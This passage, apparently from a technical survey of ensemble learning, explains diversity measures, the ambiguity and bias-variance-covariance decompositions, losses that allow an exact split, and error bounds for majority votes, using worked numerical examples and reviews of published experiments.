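The second experiment dropped the requirement that every pair be equally dependent. It covered all 563 ways for three classifiers to each be right on exactly 18 of 30 inputs. The correlation fell to 0.51 for Q, 0.74 for coincident failure diversity and 0.52 for each of the other eight measures. Those eight figures match because, by the identities, all eight measures are linear functions of the mean disagreement when three members have equal accuracy. None of the eight includes F, so they all omit the same part of the gain. In one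 of the 563 arrangements, the average correlation between members' errors was slightly negative, at −0.06, which should favour the vote, but the vote's accuracy was only 0.57.

Even so, each measure had a threshold beyond which voting was certain to improve accuracy. A double fault below 0.133, the limit derived earlier, guarantees an improvement, but few real ensembles of such weak members are likely to have one that low.

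For the third experiment, they used records of 569 breast masses, each benign or malignant. They divided ten measurements of the cells into three sets in every possible way, with set sizes of 4, 4 and 2 or of 4, 3 and 3, and trained one classifier on each set. With either straight or quadratic boundaries between the classes, this gave 14,700 ensembles. No diversity measure correlated above 0.38 with the majority vote's gain over the best member. For seven other ways of combining the outputs, the highest correlation was only a little higher, at 0.47.

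Ensembles with a higher double fault or higher difficulty tended to gain slightly more, although higher values of these two measures should mean less diversity and so smaller gains. A possible reason is that weaker members share more errors but also leave more room for improvement. Kuncheva and Whitaker mention other possible reasons for the weak correlations: the gains were small, there were only three members, and neither the members' accuracies nor their dependence was held constant. These conditions are normal in practice, however, so a measure that works only under better ones is of limited use.

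The fourth experiment used ensembles of nine classifiers on two data sets, one of speech sounds and one of artificial points. Some ensembles came from bagging, which trains each member on a random sample of the training examples, drawn with replacement. Others consisted of random linear classifiers that met a minimum accuracy. Each method produced 500 ensembles per data set. This experiment correlated diversity with the ensemble's accuracy rather than its gain, and the correlations averaged only 0.08 to 0.30 across measures and combination rules.

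For bagged neural networks on the speech data, the double fault had a correlation of −0.95 with the majority vote's accuracy. The double fault equals the members' mean error rate minus half their disagreement, so this correlation may reflect the members' accuracy rather than their diversity. Shipp and Kuncheva drew a similar conclusion after comparing ten measures with ten combination rules on two data sets. Only the double fault and difficulty had a reasonable correlation with the majority vote, which didn't surprise them because both measures are indirectly connected to accuracy.

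The four experiments used classical classifiers or simulated votes, not deep networks. The neural networks in the fourth had a single hidden layer of 15 units. Kuncheva and Whitaker concluded that aiming for diverse members is sensible, but that how to measure diversity in a way that helps build better ensembles was still an unsolved problem. They recommended Q because it is simple and a value of zero means independence.

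### Choosing members by diversity

Tang and colleagues found a theoretical reason to maximize diversity, based on the margin. In a majority vote, the margin on an input is the share of members that are right minus the share that are wrong. A positive margin means the vote is right, and a larger positive margin means the vote is less close. Earlier work on boosting had shown that large margins on the training examples give a better guarantee about errors on new inputs.

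If the members' mean accuracy is p, the average margin is 2p − 1, so the smallest margin can't exceed 2p − 1. The smallest margin equals this value only when the same number of members is wrong on every input. With p held constant, this arrangement also maximizes all six diversity measures that Tang and colleagues studied.

The link between diversity and the minimum margin weakens when maximum diversity can't be reached, which is nearly always. Three members with 80 percent accuracy would need exactly 0.6 wrong votes on every input to reach it, but wrong votes come in whole numbers. Below the maximum, more diversity doesn't guarantee a larger minimum margin, because the diversity measures depend on the sum of the squared numbers of wrong votes, while the minimum margin depends only on the worst input. Trios A and B have the same sum, 84, but their minimum margins are −1/3 and −1. The minimum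 margin doesn't reliably predict the accuracy of the vote either, since trio B has the lower minimum margin and the more accurate vote.

Tang and colleagues then tested whether diversity could be used to select ensemble members. On each of 11 two-class data sets, they trained 300 support vector machines, classifiers designed to separate the classes by a wide gap. They started with the machine that had the lowest training error and added 149 others one at a time, always choosing the one that most increased a given diversity measure. The 150 machines classified new inputs by majority vote. They repeated this for 100 random splits of each data set into training and test examples. The table shows average test error rates, in percent, for five of the data sets.

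| Data set | Selected by disagreement | Selected by double fault | Selected by generalized diversity | Single machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 26.2 | 16.5 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| Waveform | 18.5 | 11.8 | 12.3 | 9.9 |
| Ringnorm | 6.5 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| Breast cancer | 25.8 | 25.4 | 25.4 | 26.8 |
| Thyroid | 7.4 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 4.9 |

Selected ensembles did better than a single machine of the same type only on the breast cancer and thyroid data. Disagreement was often the worst criterion, as expected from the identity. When selection starts from an accurate classifier, the easiest way to raise disagreement is to add classifiers that are wrong where it is right. Selecting by double fault, which penalizes shared errors, usually harmed accuracy less. Selecting by Kohavi-Wolpert variance gave the same average error rates as selecting by disagreement on all 11 data sets, because the two measures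 are proportional.

The experiment is a harsh test because, after the first choice, the procedure considered accuracy only where the diversity measure itself included it. It shows that diversity alone is a poor criterion, but not that diversity is useless. Tang and colleagues considered the existing measures good enough for generating varied candidates and visualizing ensembles, but not for choosing the final members.

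They also argued that members can become diverse without losing accuracy. In 10,000 randomly generated ensembles, higher mean accuracy was correlated with a lower sum of squared errors per input (correlation −0.97). But fewer errors make the squares smaller anyway, and the simulation contained no trained classifiers, so it doesn't rule out a trade-off in practice. Some trade-off is unavoidable for very accurate members because of the cap on disagreement.

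### Kappa-error diagrams

Margineantu and Dietterich (1997), in *Pruning Adaptive Boosting*, introduced the kappa-error diagram, which shows diversity and accuracy on separate axes. Each point represents a pair of ensemble members, with the pair's κ on the horizontal axis and its mean error rate on the vertical axis. An ensemble of L members produces L(L − 1)/2 points, and pairs toward the lower left are both more accurate and more diverse.

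This version of κ compares the classes that two classifiers predict, not whether the predictions are right. It corrects for chance agreement, which can be high when one class is common. If two classifiers each label a random 95 percent of patients "healthy", independently of each other, they agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5 percent of patients by chance, and their κ is zero.

The diagram came from work on reducing the memory that large ensembles need. Margineantu and Dietterich built ensembles of decision trees with AdaBoost, a form of boosting that gives more weight to training examples that earlier members got wrong, and then tried five ways of pruning them by discarding trees. One method kept the pairs of trees with the lowest κ. It was one of the two best methods on average over ten data sets, and on seven of them some amount of pruning made the ensemble more accurate than the full one.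 Selecting by diversity worked better here than it did for Tang and colleagues. One difference is that AdaBoost had already produced the candidates and weighted their votes by accuracy, so a poor tree had less influence.

Kuncheva, in *A Bound on Kappa-Error Diagrams for Analysis of Classifier Ensembles*, derived the lowest κ a pair of classifiers can have when κ is computed from whether their answers are right or wrong. If the pair's mean error rate e is at most one half, this minimum is −e/(1 − e), which a pair reaches when both members are equally accurate and never fail together. The minimum is −0.25 at an error rate of 20 percent and about −0.02 at 2 percent. Very accurate pairs can therefore hardly go below zero, and no pair can reach the lower left corner of the diagram, where κ and error are both lowest.

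Kuncheva also plotted five kinds of ensembles on 31 data sets. The clouds of points usually lay far from the limit, so better pairs of classifiers could exist in principle. The most accurate ensembles were mainly those with accurate members, which Kuncheva took as evidence that individual accuracy matters more than diversity. The combined plot is weak evidence for this because an easy data set makes both members and ensembles accurate, and because the plot shows each ensemble's accuracy rather than its gain. Simulated trios and a closer look at one data set supported the same conclusion, but they also compared accuracies rather than gains.

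Comparing methods on the same data set avoids the first of these problems. Dietterich's *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees* (1999) did this for bagging, AdaBoost and the randomized trees described earlier. On a typical data set, bagged trees formed a tight cluster of accurate but similar pairs, randomized trees were somewhat less accurate and more diverse, and AdaBoost's trees varied widely in both accuracy and diversity. Dietterich saw a clear trade-off between accuracy and diversity among these pairs. Kuncheva and Whitaker found no such relation between average accuracy and average Q across their bagged and random ensembles, and suggested that averaging over a whole ensemble might hide a pattern visible among pairs.

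More diverse ensembles were not always more accurate. On the medical data set "sick", AdaBoost was the most diverse method and the most accurate, but randomized trees were no more accurate than bagged trees despite being more diverse. On the genetics data set "splice", AdaBoost was again the most diverse, but randomized trees had the lowest error rate. Dietterich attributed this partly to the many inaccurate trees in the AdaBoost ensemble.

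Wrong labels made the difference between AdaBoost and bagging much larger. When Dietterich gave random incorrect labels to 20 percent of the examples in nine data sets, AdaBoost lost to bagging on six and won on none. Without the wrong labels, it had won on five and lost on none. On the "sick" data, about half of AdaBoost's total training weight went to the mislabeled fifth of the examples. Its trees moved toward an error rate of 45 percent and a κ near zero, as nearly random guessing would produce. Bagged trees also became more diverse with the noise, but their vote lost much less accuracy.

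## When can an ensemble's loss be split exactly into accuracy and diversity?

Trios A and B had the same pairwise tables but different votes, so those tables could not explain their gains. Gains can be explained more exactly when members output numbers or probabilities instead of class labels. A loss function then penalizes each prediction for differing from the correct answer. For some loss functions, an ensemble's loss equals its members' average loss minus a term measuring how much their predictions differ, and computing that term doesn't require the correct answer.

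### Squared loss and the ambiguity decomposition

Suppose M models each predict a number, such as the price of a house. Let fᵢ be the prediction of model i, y the correct value and f̄ the mean of the predictions, which the ensemble outputs. The squared loss of a prediction is its squared distance from y. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, split the ensemble's loss into two parts:

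(f̄ − y)² = mean of (fᵢ − y)² − mean of (fᵢ − f̄)²

The first term on the right is the members' average loss. The second is the ambiguity, the spread of the members' predictions around the ensemble's prediction.

Brown and colleagues give a short proof. Write fᵢ − y as (fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − y) and square it:

(fᵢ − y)² = (fᵢ − f̄)² + (f̄ − y)² + 2(fᵢ − f̄)(f̄ − y)

Averaging over the members removes the last term, because deviations from a mean add up to zero. Rearranging the rest gives the decomposition. The same proof works for a weighted average if the weights add up to one and every mean in the formula uses them.

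For example, suppose the correct value is 1 and three models predict 0.6, 0.9 and 0.6. Their losses are 0.16, 0.01 and 0.16, with an average of 0.11. The ensemble predicts the average of the three predictions, 0.7, so its loss is 0.09. The models' squared distances from 0.7 are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.01, so the ambiguity is their average, 0.02, and 0.09 = 0.11 − 0.02.

Ambiguity can't be negative, which is why the ensemble's loss never exceeds the members' average loss. This guarantee doesn't extend to the best member, whose loss in the example is 0.01, a ninth of the ensemble's. Subtracting both sides of the decomposition from the best member's loss gives the condition for beating that member:

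gain over the best member = ambiguity − (average loss − best member's loss)

Here the gain is 0.02 − 0.10 = −0.08. An ensemble beats its best member only if its ambiguity exceeds the gap between the members' average loss and the best member's loss. This holds for a single input and for averages over a test set.

Brown and colleagues defend the comparison with the average member by pointing out that nobody knows which member is best on a given input. In the example, picking a member at random gives an expected loss of 0.11, compared with the ensemble's 0.09. This is a good reason to average when the members are about equally good overall. It is a weaker reason when one member is clearly better across many inputs, because we can then use a labeled validation set to identify it.

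The ambiguity does not depend on the correct value y, so Krogh and Vedelsby could define it as an average over unlabeled data. They combined it with cross-validation, which tests each model on examples left out of its training, to estimate the ensemble's error on new inputs. Sollich and Krogh describe this estimate as the weighted average of the members' test errors minus the estimated ambiguity. They warn that choosing the weights to minimize the ensemble's training error can easily lead to overfitting. Choosing the weights to minimize this estimate instead makes it biased, though they expect the bias to be small for large ensembles.

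### Bias, variance and covariance

The ambiguity decomposition describes one set of trained models. Training them again on different data, or from different random starts, would produce different predictions. Ueda and Nakano (1996), in *Generalization error of ensemble estimators*, analyzed the expected loss over all such possibilities. For a fixed correct value y, their result is:

expected loss = (expected ensemble prediction − y)² + variance/M + (1 − 1/M) × covariance

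The first term is the ensemble's bias, the error that remains after averaging over every possible training run. The variance is the average spread of a single member's prediction from one training run to the next. The covariance, averaged over all pairs, measures whether two members tend to be too high or too low together. Suppose five unbiased members each have a variance of 0.04 and each pair has a covariance of 0.01. The expected loss is 0.04/5 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.016, compared with 0.04 for a single member. Adding more such members lowers the expected loss toward 0.01 but never below it. *Bias, Variance and the Combination of Least Squares Estimators* also makes the point that the variance part shrinks in proportion to the number of models, but the covariance part remains unless the models are nearly uncorrelated.

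Brown and colleagues used this formula to explain why simply maximizing ambiguity doesn't work. If all members have the same expected prediction, the expected ambiguity is (1 − 1/M) × (variance − covariance), or 0.024 in the example. Higher variance increases the ambiguity, but it increases the members' average loss slightly more. Lower covariance increases the ambiguity without increasing that loss.

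### Matching the combination rule to the loss

The ambiguity decomposition holds for squared loss when the ensemble averages its predictions. It can fail with a different loss or a different way of combining predictions. If the ensemble in the first example output the median prediction, 0.6, instead of the mean, its squared loss would be 0.16, which is higher than its members' average loss of 0.11.

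*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* extends the decomposition to other losses by choosing a combination rule to fit each loss. The rule outputs the value that, if it were the correct answer, would give the members the lowest average loss. For squared loss, this is the mean of the members' predictions.

The extension starts from a general version of the split into bias and variance. Imagine training one model many times. Its central prediction is the one that the matching rule would give for all these training runs. For suitable losses, the model's expected loss is then the sum of three parts:

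- Noise is the loss that even the best possible prediction would have, because the labels are partly random.
- Bias is the loss of the central prediction, measured against the best possible prediction.
- Variance is the average loss of the individual predictions, measured against the central prediction.

Now replace the many training runs with the M members of an ensemble, each with equal weight. The central prediction becomes the ensemble's prediction, and the variance becomes the ambiguity. The split then says that the members' average loss equals the ensemble's loss plus the ambiguity, which is the ambiguity decomposition again. Splitting each member's expected loss into noise, bias and variance gives the full result:

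expected ensemble loss = noise + average bias + average variance − diversity

Diversity here is the expected ambiguity over training runs. It subtracts from the loss and does not depend on the label, but its formula differs between loss functions.

This works for a family of losses called Bregman divergences, which include squared loss. To construct one, draw a smooth, strictly convex curve φ and its tangent at the prediction q. The loss is the vertical gap between the curve and the tangent at the correct value y:

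loss = φ(y) − φ(q) − φ′(q) × (y − q)

With φ(q) = q², this simplifies to (y − q)². The formula also shows why the rule has to match the loss. When we subtract the ensemble's loss from the members' average loss to get the gain, φ(y) cancels, and the only remaining term that contains y is y multiplied by the difference between the ensemble's slope φ′ and the members' average slope. The gain is therefore independent of the correct answer only if those two slopes are equal. The matching rule makes them equal by outputting the prediction whose slope is the average of the members' slopes.

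The table shows the resulting rules, with the outputs for two members that predict 0.9 and 0.5.

| Loss | Matching rule | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Squared loss | Arithmetic mean | 0.70 |
| Two-class cross-entropy | Normalized geometric mean | 0.75 |
| Poisson loss, used for counts | Geometric mean | 0.67 |
| Itakura-Saito loss, used for positive quantities | Harmonic mean | 0.64 |

*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* left open which losses can be split this way. Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, answered the question for continuous losses that are never negative and are zero only when the prediction is exactly right. Among these, only Bregman divergences and losses that become Bregman divergences after a reversible change of variables can be split this way. To prove this, Heskes shifts two predictions slightly in a way that leaves their central prediction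 unchanged. The bias must then stay the same for every possible label, and this requirement determines the form of the loss.

Absolute loss, the distance between the prediction and the correct value, is therefore excluded. Its matching rule for combining predictions is the median. If three models predict 0, 0 and 3, the median is 0. When the correct value is −1, the ensemble's loss is 1 and the members' average loss is 2. When the correct value is 3, the ensemble's loss is 3 and the average is still 2. With the same predictions, the ensemble's loss can therefore be lower or higher than its members' average, depending on the correct value.

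### Averaging logits or averaging probabilities

Classifiers that output probabilities usually learn by minimizing cross-entropy. On one input, this loss is −ln q, where q is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. It is zero when q is 1 and grows without limit as q approaches zero.

The matching rule, the normalized geometric mean, multiplies the members' probabilities for each class, takes the M-th root, and divides the results by their sum so they add up to one. For a neural network, this is the same as averaging the logits, the raw class scores it turns into probabilities. With two classes, the difference between the logits is the log odds, ln[q/(1 − q)], where q is the probability of one class. If two members give that class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, their log odds are ln 9 and zero. The average is ln 3, or odds of three to one, which is a probability of 0.75.

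If Z is the sum over classes of the geometric means of the members' probabilities, before normalization, the ensemble's loss is exactly the members' average loss plus ln Z. Z can't exceed one, so ln Z is zero or negative, and the ambiguity is −ln Z. Computing Z requires the members' probabilities for every class, but it doesn't require knowing which class is correct.

Many ensembles of neural networks, including deep ensembles, average probabilities instead. The Jensen gap is the members' average loss minus the loss of this averaged prediction. For cross-entropy, it depends only on the probabilities that the members give to the correct class:

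Jensen gap = ln(arithmetic mean / geometric mean of the correct-class probabilities)

The arithmetic mean is never smaller than the geometric mean, so the Jensen gap is never negative. Averaging probabilities therefore also ensures that the ensemble's loss never exceeds the average loss of its members. But the gap depends on the label, so *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* calls this term "dependency" instead of diversity. The table compares the two rules for two members that give class 1 probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5.

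| | Class 1 is correct | Class 2 is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Members' average loss | 0.399 | 1.498 |
| Loss of geometric mean | 0.288 | 1.386 |
| Ambiguity | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Loss of arithmetic mean | 0.357 | 1.204 |
| Jensen gap | 0.04 | 0.29 |

Averaging logits gives a lower loss than averaging probabilities if class 1 is correct, but a higher loss if class 2 is. An exact decomposition is no reason to expect the matching rule to predict better, and *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* doesn't claim that it does. The geometric mean is especially sensitive to a member that is confidently wrong. If three members give the correct one of two classes probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001, the arithmetic mean is 0.60, but the normalized geometric mean is only 0.30, so an ensemble using the geometric mean picks the wrong class.

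The best member in the table has a lower loss than either ensemble, at 0.105 if class 1 is correct and 0.693 if class 2 is. This always happens with two classes and one input, because both kinds of average lie between the members' lowest and highest probabilities for the correct class. An ensemble can still beat its best member over several inputs if different members do well on different ones. Suppose one member gives the correct class 0.9 on one input and 0.5 on another, and a second member does the reverse. Each member's average loss is 0.399, but the ensemble's is 0.288 with averaged logits and 0.357 with averaged probabilities.

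With more than two classes, the Jensen gap can be zero even when the networks disagree in a way that changes the ensemble's prediction. In the earlier example, two networks were wrong in different ways, and averaging their probabilities produced the right answer. Both networks gave the correct class a probability of 0.4, so their average did too. The cross-entropy therefore did not change, and the Jensen gap was zero. An ensemble can thus improve accuracy without improving loss, even when both are measured against the same baseline.

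The exact decomposition is easy to misapply. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) combined five language models' forecasts on 113 yes-or-no questions about future events. They explain their results with the ambiguity decomposition, extended to logarithmic scores. But they average probabilities and score them with a rescaled cross-entropy, so the combined forecast's improvement over the average individual score is a Jensen gap, which depends on the outcome. Their measure of diversity, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, doesn't depend on the outcome, so it can't equal this improvement in general. For forecasts of 0.9 and 0.5, the divergence is about 0.10 whatever the outcome, while the Jensen gap is 0.04 if the answer is yes and 0.29 if it is no.

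Aitchison and colleagues' main finding does not depend on the decomposition. They tried 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among the models. The best team used two forecasts from a fine-tuned open-weight model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Excluding Grok 4 lowered the best possible team score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where always answering 50 percent earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1 points each. Grok 4 was third best alone, but its forecasts were less similar to the other models' forecasts. The teams were selected and scored on the same questions, and the paper gave no confidence intervals, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain.

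### More diversity with the same bias and variance

Diversity is subtracted in the decomposition, but increasing it is certain to reduce the expected loss only if the average bias and variance stay the same. Changing the members to make them more diverse usually changes their bias or variance too. Suppose the third model in the first example predicts 0 instead of 0.6. The ambiguity rises from 0.02 to 0.14, but the members' average loss rises from 0.11 to 0.39, so the ensemble's loss rises from 0.09 to 0.25.

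When all members come from the same kind of model and training procedure, diversity also can't exceed their average variance. The members' central predictions are then identical, so the ensemble has the same bias as each member and can reduce only the variance. Diversity is exactly the size of that reduction.

Mixing different kinds of models can also reduce bias. Suppose the correct value is 1, one kind of model has a central prediction of 0.8, and another has 1.2. Each has a bias of 0.04 under squared loss, but their average has a central prediction of 1, so the ensemble has no bias. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* calls this difference between the average bias and the ensemble's bias "disparity". The bias terms in the two decompositions differ by this amount, because Ueda and Nakano use the ensemble's bias instead of the average bias.

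Experiments on California house prices show the ceiling. As the number of bagged regression trees increased, the average bias and variance stayed constant, so the whole improvement came from greater diversity. A single tree with a maximum depth of 8 had a squared loss of 0.47. The loss was 0.35 for 30 bagged trees of that depth, 0.30 for 30 without a depth limit, and 0.28 for a random forest, which also randomly selects the features each split may use. For the unlimited bagged trees, diversity canceled nearly all the variance, leaving a loss close to the average bias of about 0.28, so adding more trees of the same kind could hardly have helped.

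The comparison between small and large neural networks used MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. Each network had one hidden layer, with 20 units in the small networks and 100 in the large ones. The ensembles used bagging and combined the networks' outputs with the normalized geometric mean. Training was repeated 100 times, each time starting from a random 90 percent of the training data, to estimate bias, variance and diversity.

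The small networks were considerably more diverse, but the large networks formed the better ensemble because their lower average bias and variance outweighed their lower diversity. Textbooks often say that variance increases with capacity, but these results showed the opposite, as have other recent experiments. The result shows that higher diversity can accompany a worse ensemble. It doesn't show that larger networks always form better ensembles, since these were shallow networks on an easy task.

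The same experiment shows how a diversity measure can look more useful than it is. As the number of networks in the ensemble varied, the squared correlation between the diversity term and the gain over the average member's error rate was 0.998 for small networks and 0.992 for large ones. This close match is unsurprising because only diversity changes with ensemble size. When the ensemble was fixed at ten bagged trees and the depth of the trees varied, the squared correlation fell to about 0.59, because bias and variance changed as well.

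An ensemble can also gain more over its average member because its members are weaker. With 20 trees on MNIST, a random forest's error rate was about 14.5 percentage points below that of its average tree, compared with about 9 points for bagging. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* attributes the difference entirely to the forest's greater diversity. But in a separate comparison using majority votes, the forest's trees also had much more variance, and forests did worse than bagged ensembles when both were small and better when both were large. The forest's advantage over bagging was therefore smaller than the difference in gains suggests.

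### Why votes have no label-free diversity term

The error rate is the average of the 0/1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The combination rule that matches this loss is the majority vote, because the most popular class differs from the fewest members' answers. But the 0/1 loss has no exact split of the kind above. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* proves that the ensemble's gain over its average member depends on the label under every combination rule.

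For example, suppose three members of a five-member ensemble choose class 1 and two choose class 2. If the ensemble chooses class 1 and is right, its loss is 0 and the members' average loss is 0.4, so the gain is 0.4. If class 2 is correct, the ensemble's loss is 1 and the average is 0.6, so the gain is −0.4. If the ensemble chooses class 2 instead, the gain is −0.6 when class 1 is correct and 0.6 when class 2 is correct. Whatever rule the ensemble follows, combining the same five answers can help or hurt, depending on the label. The same problem occurs with more than two classes.

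The ensemble's gain over its average member still exists, and *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* calls it the "diversity-effect". It is the members' average error rate minus the ensemble's error rate, so subtracting it from the average gives the ensemble's error rate by definition. It can be negative, and computing it requires labels.

Brown and Kuncheva found a more informative way to divide this gain. For a vote between two classes by an odd number of members, let s be the share that disagree with the result on a given input.

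If the vote is right, the members that disagree with it are wrong. The members' average error on this input is s and the ensemble's error is 0, so the ensemble's error is the average error minus s. If the vote is wrong, the members that disagree with it are right. The average error is then 1 − s and the ensemble's error is 1, which is the average error plus s. Averaging over all inputs gives:

ensemble error rate = average member error rate − good diversity + bad diversity

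Good diversity is the average of s over all inputs, with s set to zero where the vote is wrong. Bad diversity is the same average, but with s set to zero where the vote is right. With more than two classes, the derivation still works if bad diversity counts only the members that give the correct answer, because a member that disagrees with a wrong vote may also be wrong.

In trio A, exactly one member is wrong on 36 of the 100 inputs, so good diversity is 0.36/3 = 0.12. Exactly two are wrong on 12 inputs, so bad diversity is 0.12/3 = 0.04. The vote's error rate is therefore 0.20 − 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.12. Trio B has good diversity of 0.16 and no bad diversity, so its error rate is 0.20 − 0.16 = 0.04. Total disagreement with the vote is 0.16 in both trios, and labels are needed to tell how much of it helps.

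Brown and Kuncheva also describe the split in terms of wasted votes. When the majority vote is right, correct votes beyond the bare majority are wasted, so more disagreement means less waste. When the majority vote is wrong, every correct vote is wasted. For three members of accuracy 0.6, the best arrangement of errors gives a good diversity of 0.3 and no bad diversity, while the worst gives no good diversity and a bad diversity of 0.2.

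They tested the decomposition on artificial points in a square, with two classes arranged like a tilted checkerboard. Each classifier was a random straight line, with the classes assigned to its two sides so that it was right more than half the time. They made two pools of 2,000 classifiers, one in which most were only slightly better than guessing and another with the most accurate 2,000 of 8,000. From each pool, they drew 50 ensembles of every size from 1 to 1,001 members.

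Ensembles of weaker classifiers had more of both good and bad diversity. They also improved more on their average member, but never reached as low an error rate as ensembles from the more accurate pool. Among three-member ensembles, the balance between good and bad diversity varied widely, and a few ensembles came close to the best possible arrangement. With 1,001 members, all ensembles from the same pool had nearly the same balance.

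Brown and Kuncheva hoped that future algorithms might increase good diversity while limiting bad diversity, but found it hard to recommend a direct way to do so. This is hard because telling the two apart requires the label, which is available for training examples but not for the new inputs the ensemble votes on.

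## How much disagreement does a majority vote need?

Disagreement among the members and their average error rate together limit how high or low a majority vote's error rate can be. Disagreement doesn't determine that error rate, because the error of a majority vote has no diversity term that we can compute without labels.

The limits in this section are based on W, the share of members that are wrong on a given input. The average of W over all inputs is the members' average error rate. When the vote is wrong, W is at least 1/2, even with more than two classes.

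### Older bounds

The simplest bound is the factor-two limit given earlier, which follows because W is at least 1/2 on every input that the vote gets wrong:

vote's error rate ≤ 2 × average error rate

*Chebyshev-Cantelli PAC-Bayes-Bennett Inequality for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2021) points out that this bound's main weakness is that it ignores correlations between members.

Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, included those correlations. The margin of a forest on an input is the share of trees that vote for the right class minus the largest share for any wrong class. The forest's strength, s, is its average margin. With two classes, ρ̄ is the correlation between two trees' errors, averaged over pairs. If s is positive:

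forest's error rate ≤ ρ̄(1 − s²)/s²

Trees with 80 percent accuracy on two classes have a strength of 0.6. If the correlation between them is 0.1, the forest's error rate is at most 0.18, but at a correlation of 0.3 the bound rises to 0.53, far above the 0.2 error rate of a single tree. Breiman expected the bound to be loose and used it mainly as a guide to building forests by reducing the correlation while keeping the trees strong.

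The C-bound uses the margin's average and its average square, and also requires a positive average margin:

vote's error rate ≤ 1 − (average margin)² / (average squared margin)

For equally accurate trees in the same example, the limits are 0.15 and 0.35. *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015) derives the factor-two bound from the average margin alone, and the C-bound from the average margin and the average squared margin.

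A fourth bound uses the double fault. If we draw two members at random, allowing the same one twice, both are wrong on an input with probability W². Since W² is at least 1/4 whenever the vote is wrong, the vote's error rate is at most four times the average of W². *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2020) turns this bound into a guarantee we can compute from a labeled sample.

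These bounds are of little use for the three voters of accuracy 0.6 whose vote reached 0.9. The factor-two bound, the C-bound and the double-fault bound all put the vote's error rate at no more than 0.8, but it is actually 0.1. Breiman's formula gives an upper bound of 4, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026) still presents the factor-two and double-fault bounds as tools for analyzing votes, because the vote's error rate is hard to analyze directly.

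### The competence assumption

Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, improved these bounds by excluding ensembles that fail in unusual ways. They call an ensemble competent if, for every t from 0 to 1/2:

P(t ≤ W < 1/2) ≥ P(1/2 ≤ W ≤ 1 − t)

Here P is the share of inputs. For t = 0.4, the condition requires inputs on which 40 to 50 percent of the members are wrong to be at least as common as inputs on which 50 to 60 percent are wrong. The same must hold for every wider or narrower band around 50 percent.

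The arrangement of three voters whose vote was only 0.4 accurate is not competent. All three are right on four of the ten inputs, where W is 0, and two are wrong on each of the other six, where W is 2/3. The condition fails at t = 0, because its left side is 0.4 and its right side is 0.6. In the arrangement whose vote was 0.9 accurate, W is 1/3 on nine inputs and 1 on the tenth. The left side is 0.9 for every t up to 1/3, while the right side never exceeds 0.1. Both sides are zero for larger t, so this ensemble is competent.

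Theisen and colleagues' first theorem is that a competent ensemble never has a higher error rate than its average member. For two classes and an odd number of members, the ensemble's gain over its average member is the good diversity (wrong minorities that the vote overrules) minus the bad diversity (right minorities that it overrules). Competence means that, for any size t, minorities of size t or larger are wrong at least as often as they are right. Summing over t shows that good diversity is at least as large as bad diversity. A similar argument works with more classes, because the vote can only do better when the wrong members split their votes.

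This theorem assumes much of what it proves. With three equally weighted voters and two classes, an ensemble is competent exactly when its vote is right on at least half the inputs and is no worse than its average member. In larger ensembles, voting can help even without competence. Suppose five voters classify 100 inputs. None is wrong on 20 inputs, one is wrong on 50, two on 10 and three on 20. The vote errs on 20 percent of inputs and the average member on 26 percent, so voting helps. But votes of three to two are wrong twice as often as they are right, so the ensemble is not competent.

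Checking competence also requires labeled inputs and every member's answers, which are enough to compute the vote's error rate directly. The assumption is therefore more useful for explaining when voting helps than for predicting whether it will help a particular ensemble.

### Disagreement relative to error

A drop of one percentage point in the error rate matters more when the members err on 2 percent of inputs than when they err on 40 percent. Theisen and colleagues therefore divide both the gain and the disagreement by the members' average error rate:

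ensemble improvement rate (EIR) = (average error rate − vote's error rate) / average error rate

disagreement-error ratio (DER) = expected disagreement / average error rate

The expected disagreement is the chance that two randomly drawn members give different answers. The same member can be drawn twice, and a member never disagrees with itself, so for L equally weighted members the expected disagreement is (L − 1)/L times the mean disagreement between different members. The DER lies between 0 and 2, because two members can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong.

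The second theorem is that every competent ensemble of classifiers for K classes satisfies:

DER ≥ EIR ≥ (2(K − 1)/K) × DER − (3K − 4)/K

For two classes, the lower limit is simply DER − 1. For ten classes, it is 1.8 × DER − 2.6.

The upper limit on the gain from voting holds even without competence. On any input, the vote can improve on the average member by no more than the share of members that disagree with the vote. That share can't exceed the chance that two random members disagree, so the average gain over all inputs can't exceed the expected disagreement.

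For the lower limit, Theisen and colleagues apply the competence argument to squares. This shows that the vote's error rate is at most twice the average of W², half of what the older double-fault bound allows. With two classes, the average of W² equals the average error rate minus half the expected disagreement, so:

vote's error rate ≤ 2 × average error rate − expected disagreement

Dividing by the average error rate and rearranging gives EIR ≥ DER − 1. With more than two classes, some disagreement is between two wrong answers, which doesn't help the vote as much. The general formula allows for the worst case, in which the wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong classes.

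The table applies these definitions to ensembles of three from earlier sections, all with two classes. The last column is in percentage points.

| Three voters | DER | EIR | Gain over the best member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy 0.6, vote 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 30 |
| Accuracy 0.6, vote 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 20 |
| Accuracy 0.6, independent errors | 0.80 | 0.12 | 5 |
| Accuracy 0.6, vote 0.4 | 0.67 | −0.50 | −20 |
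| Trio A | 1.07 | 0.40 | 8 |
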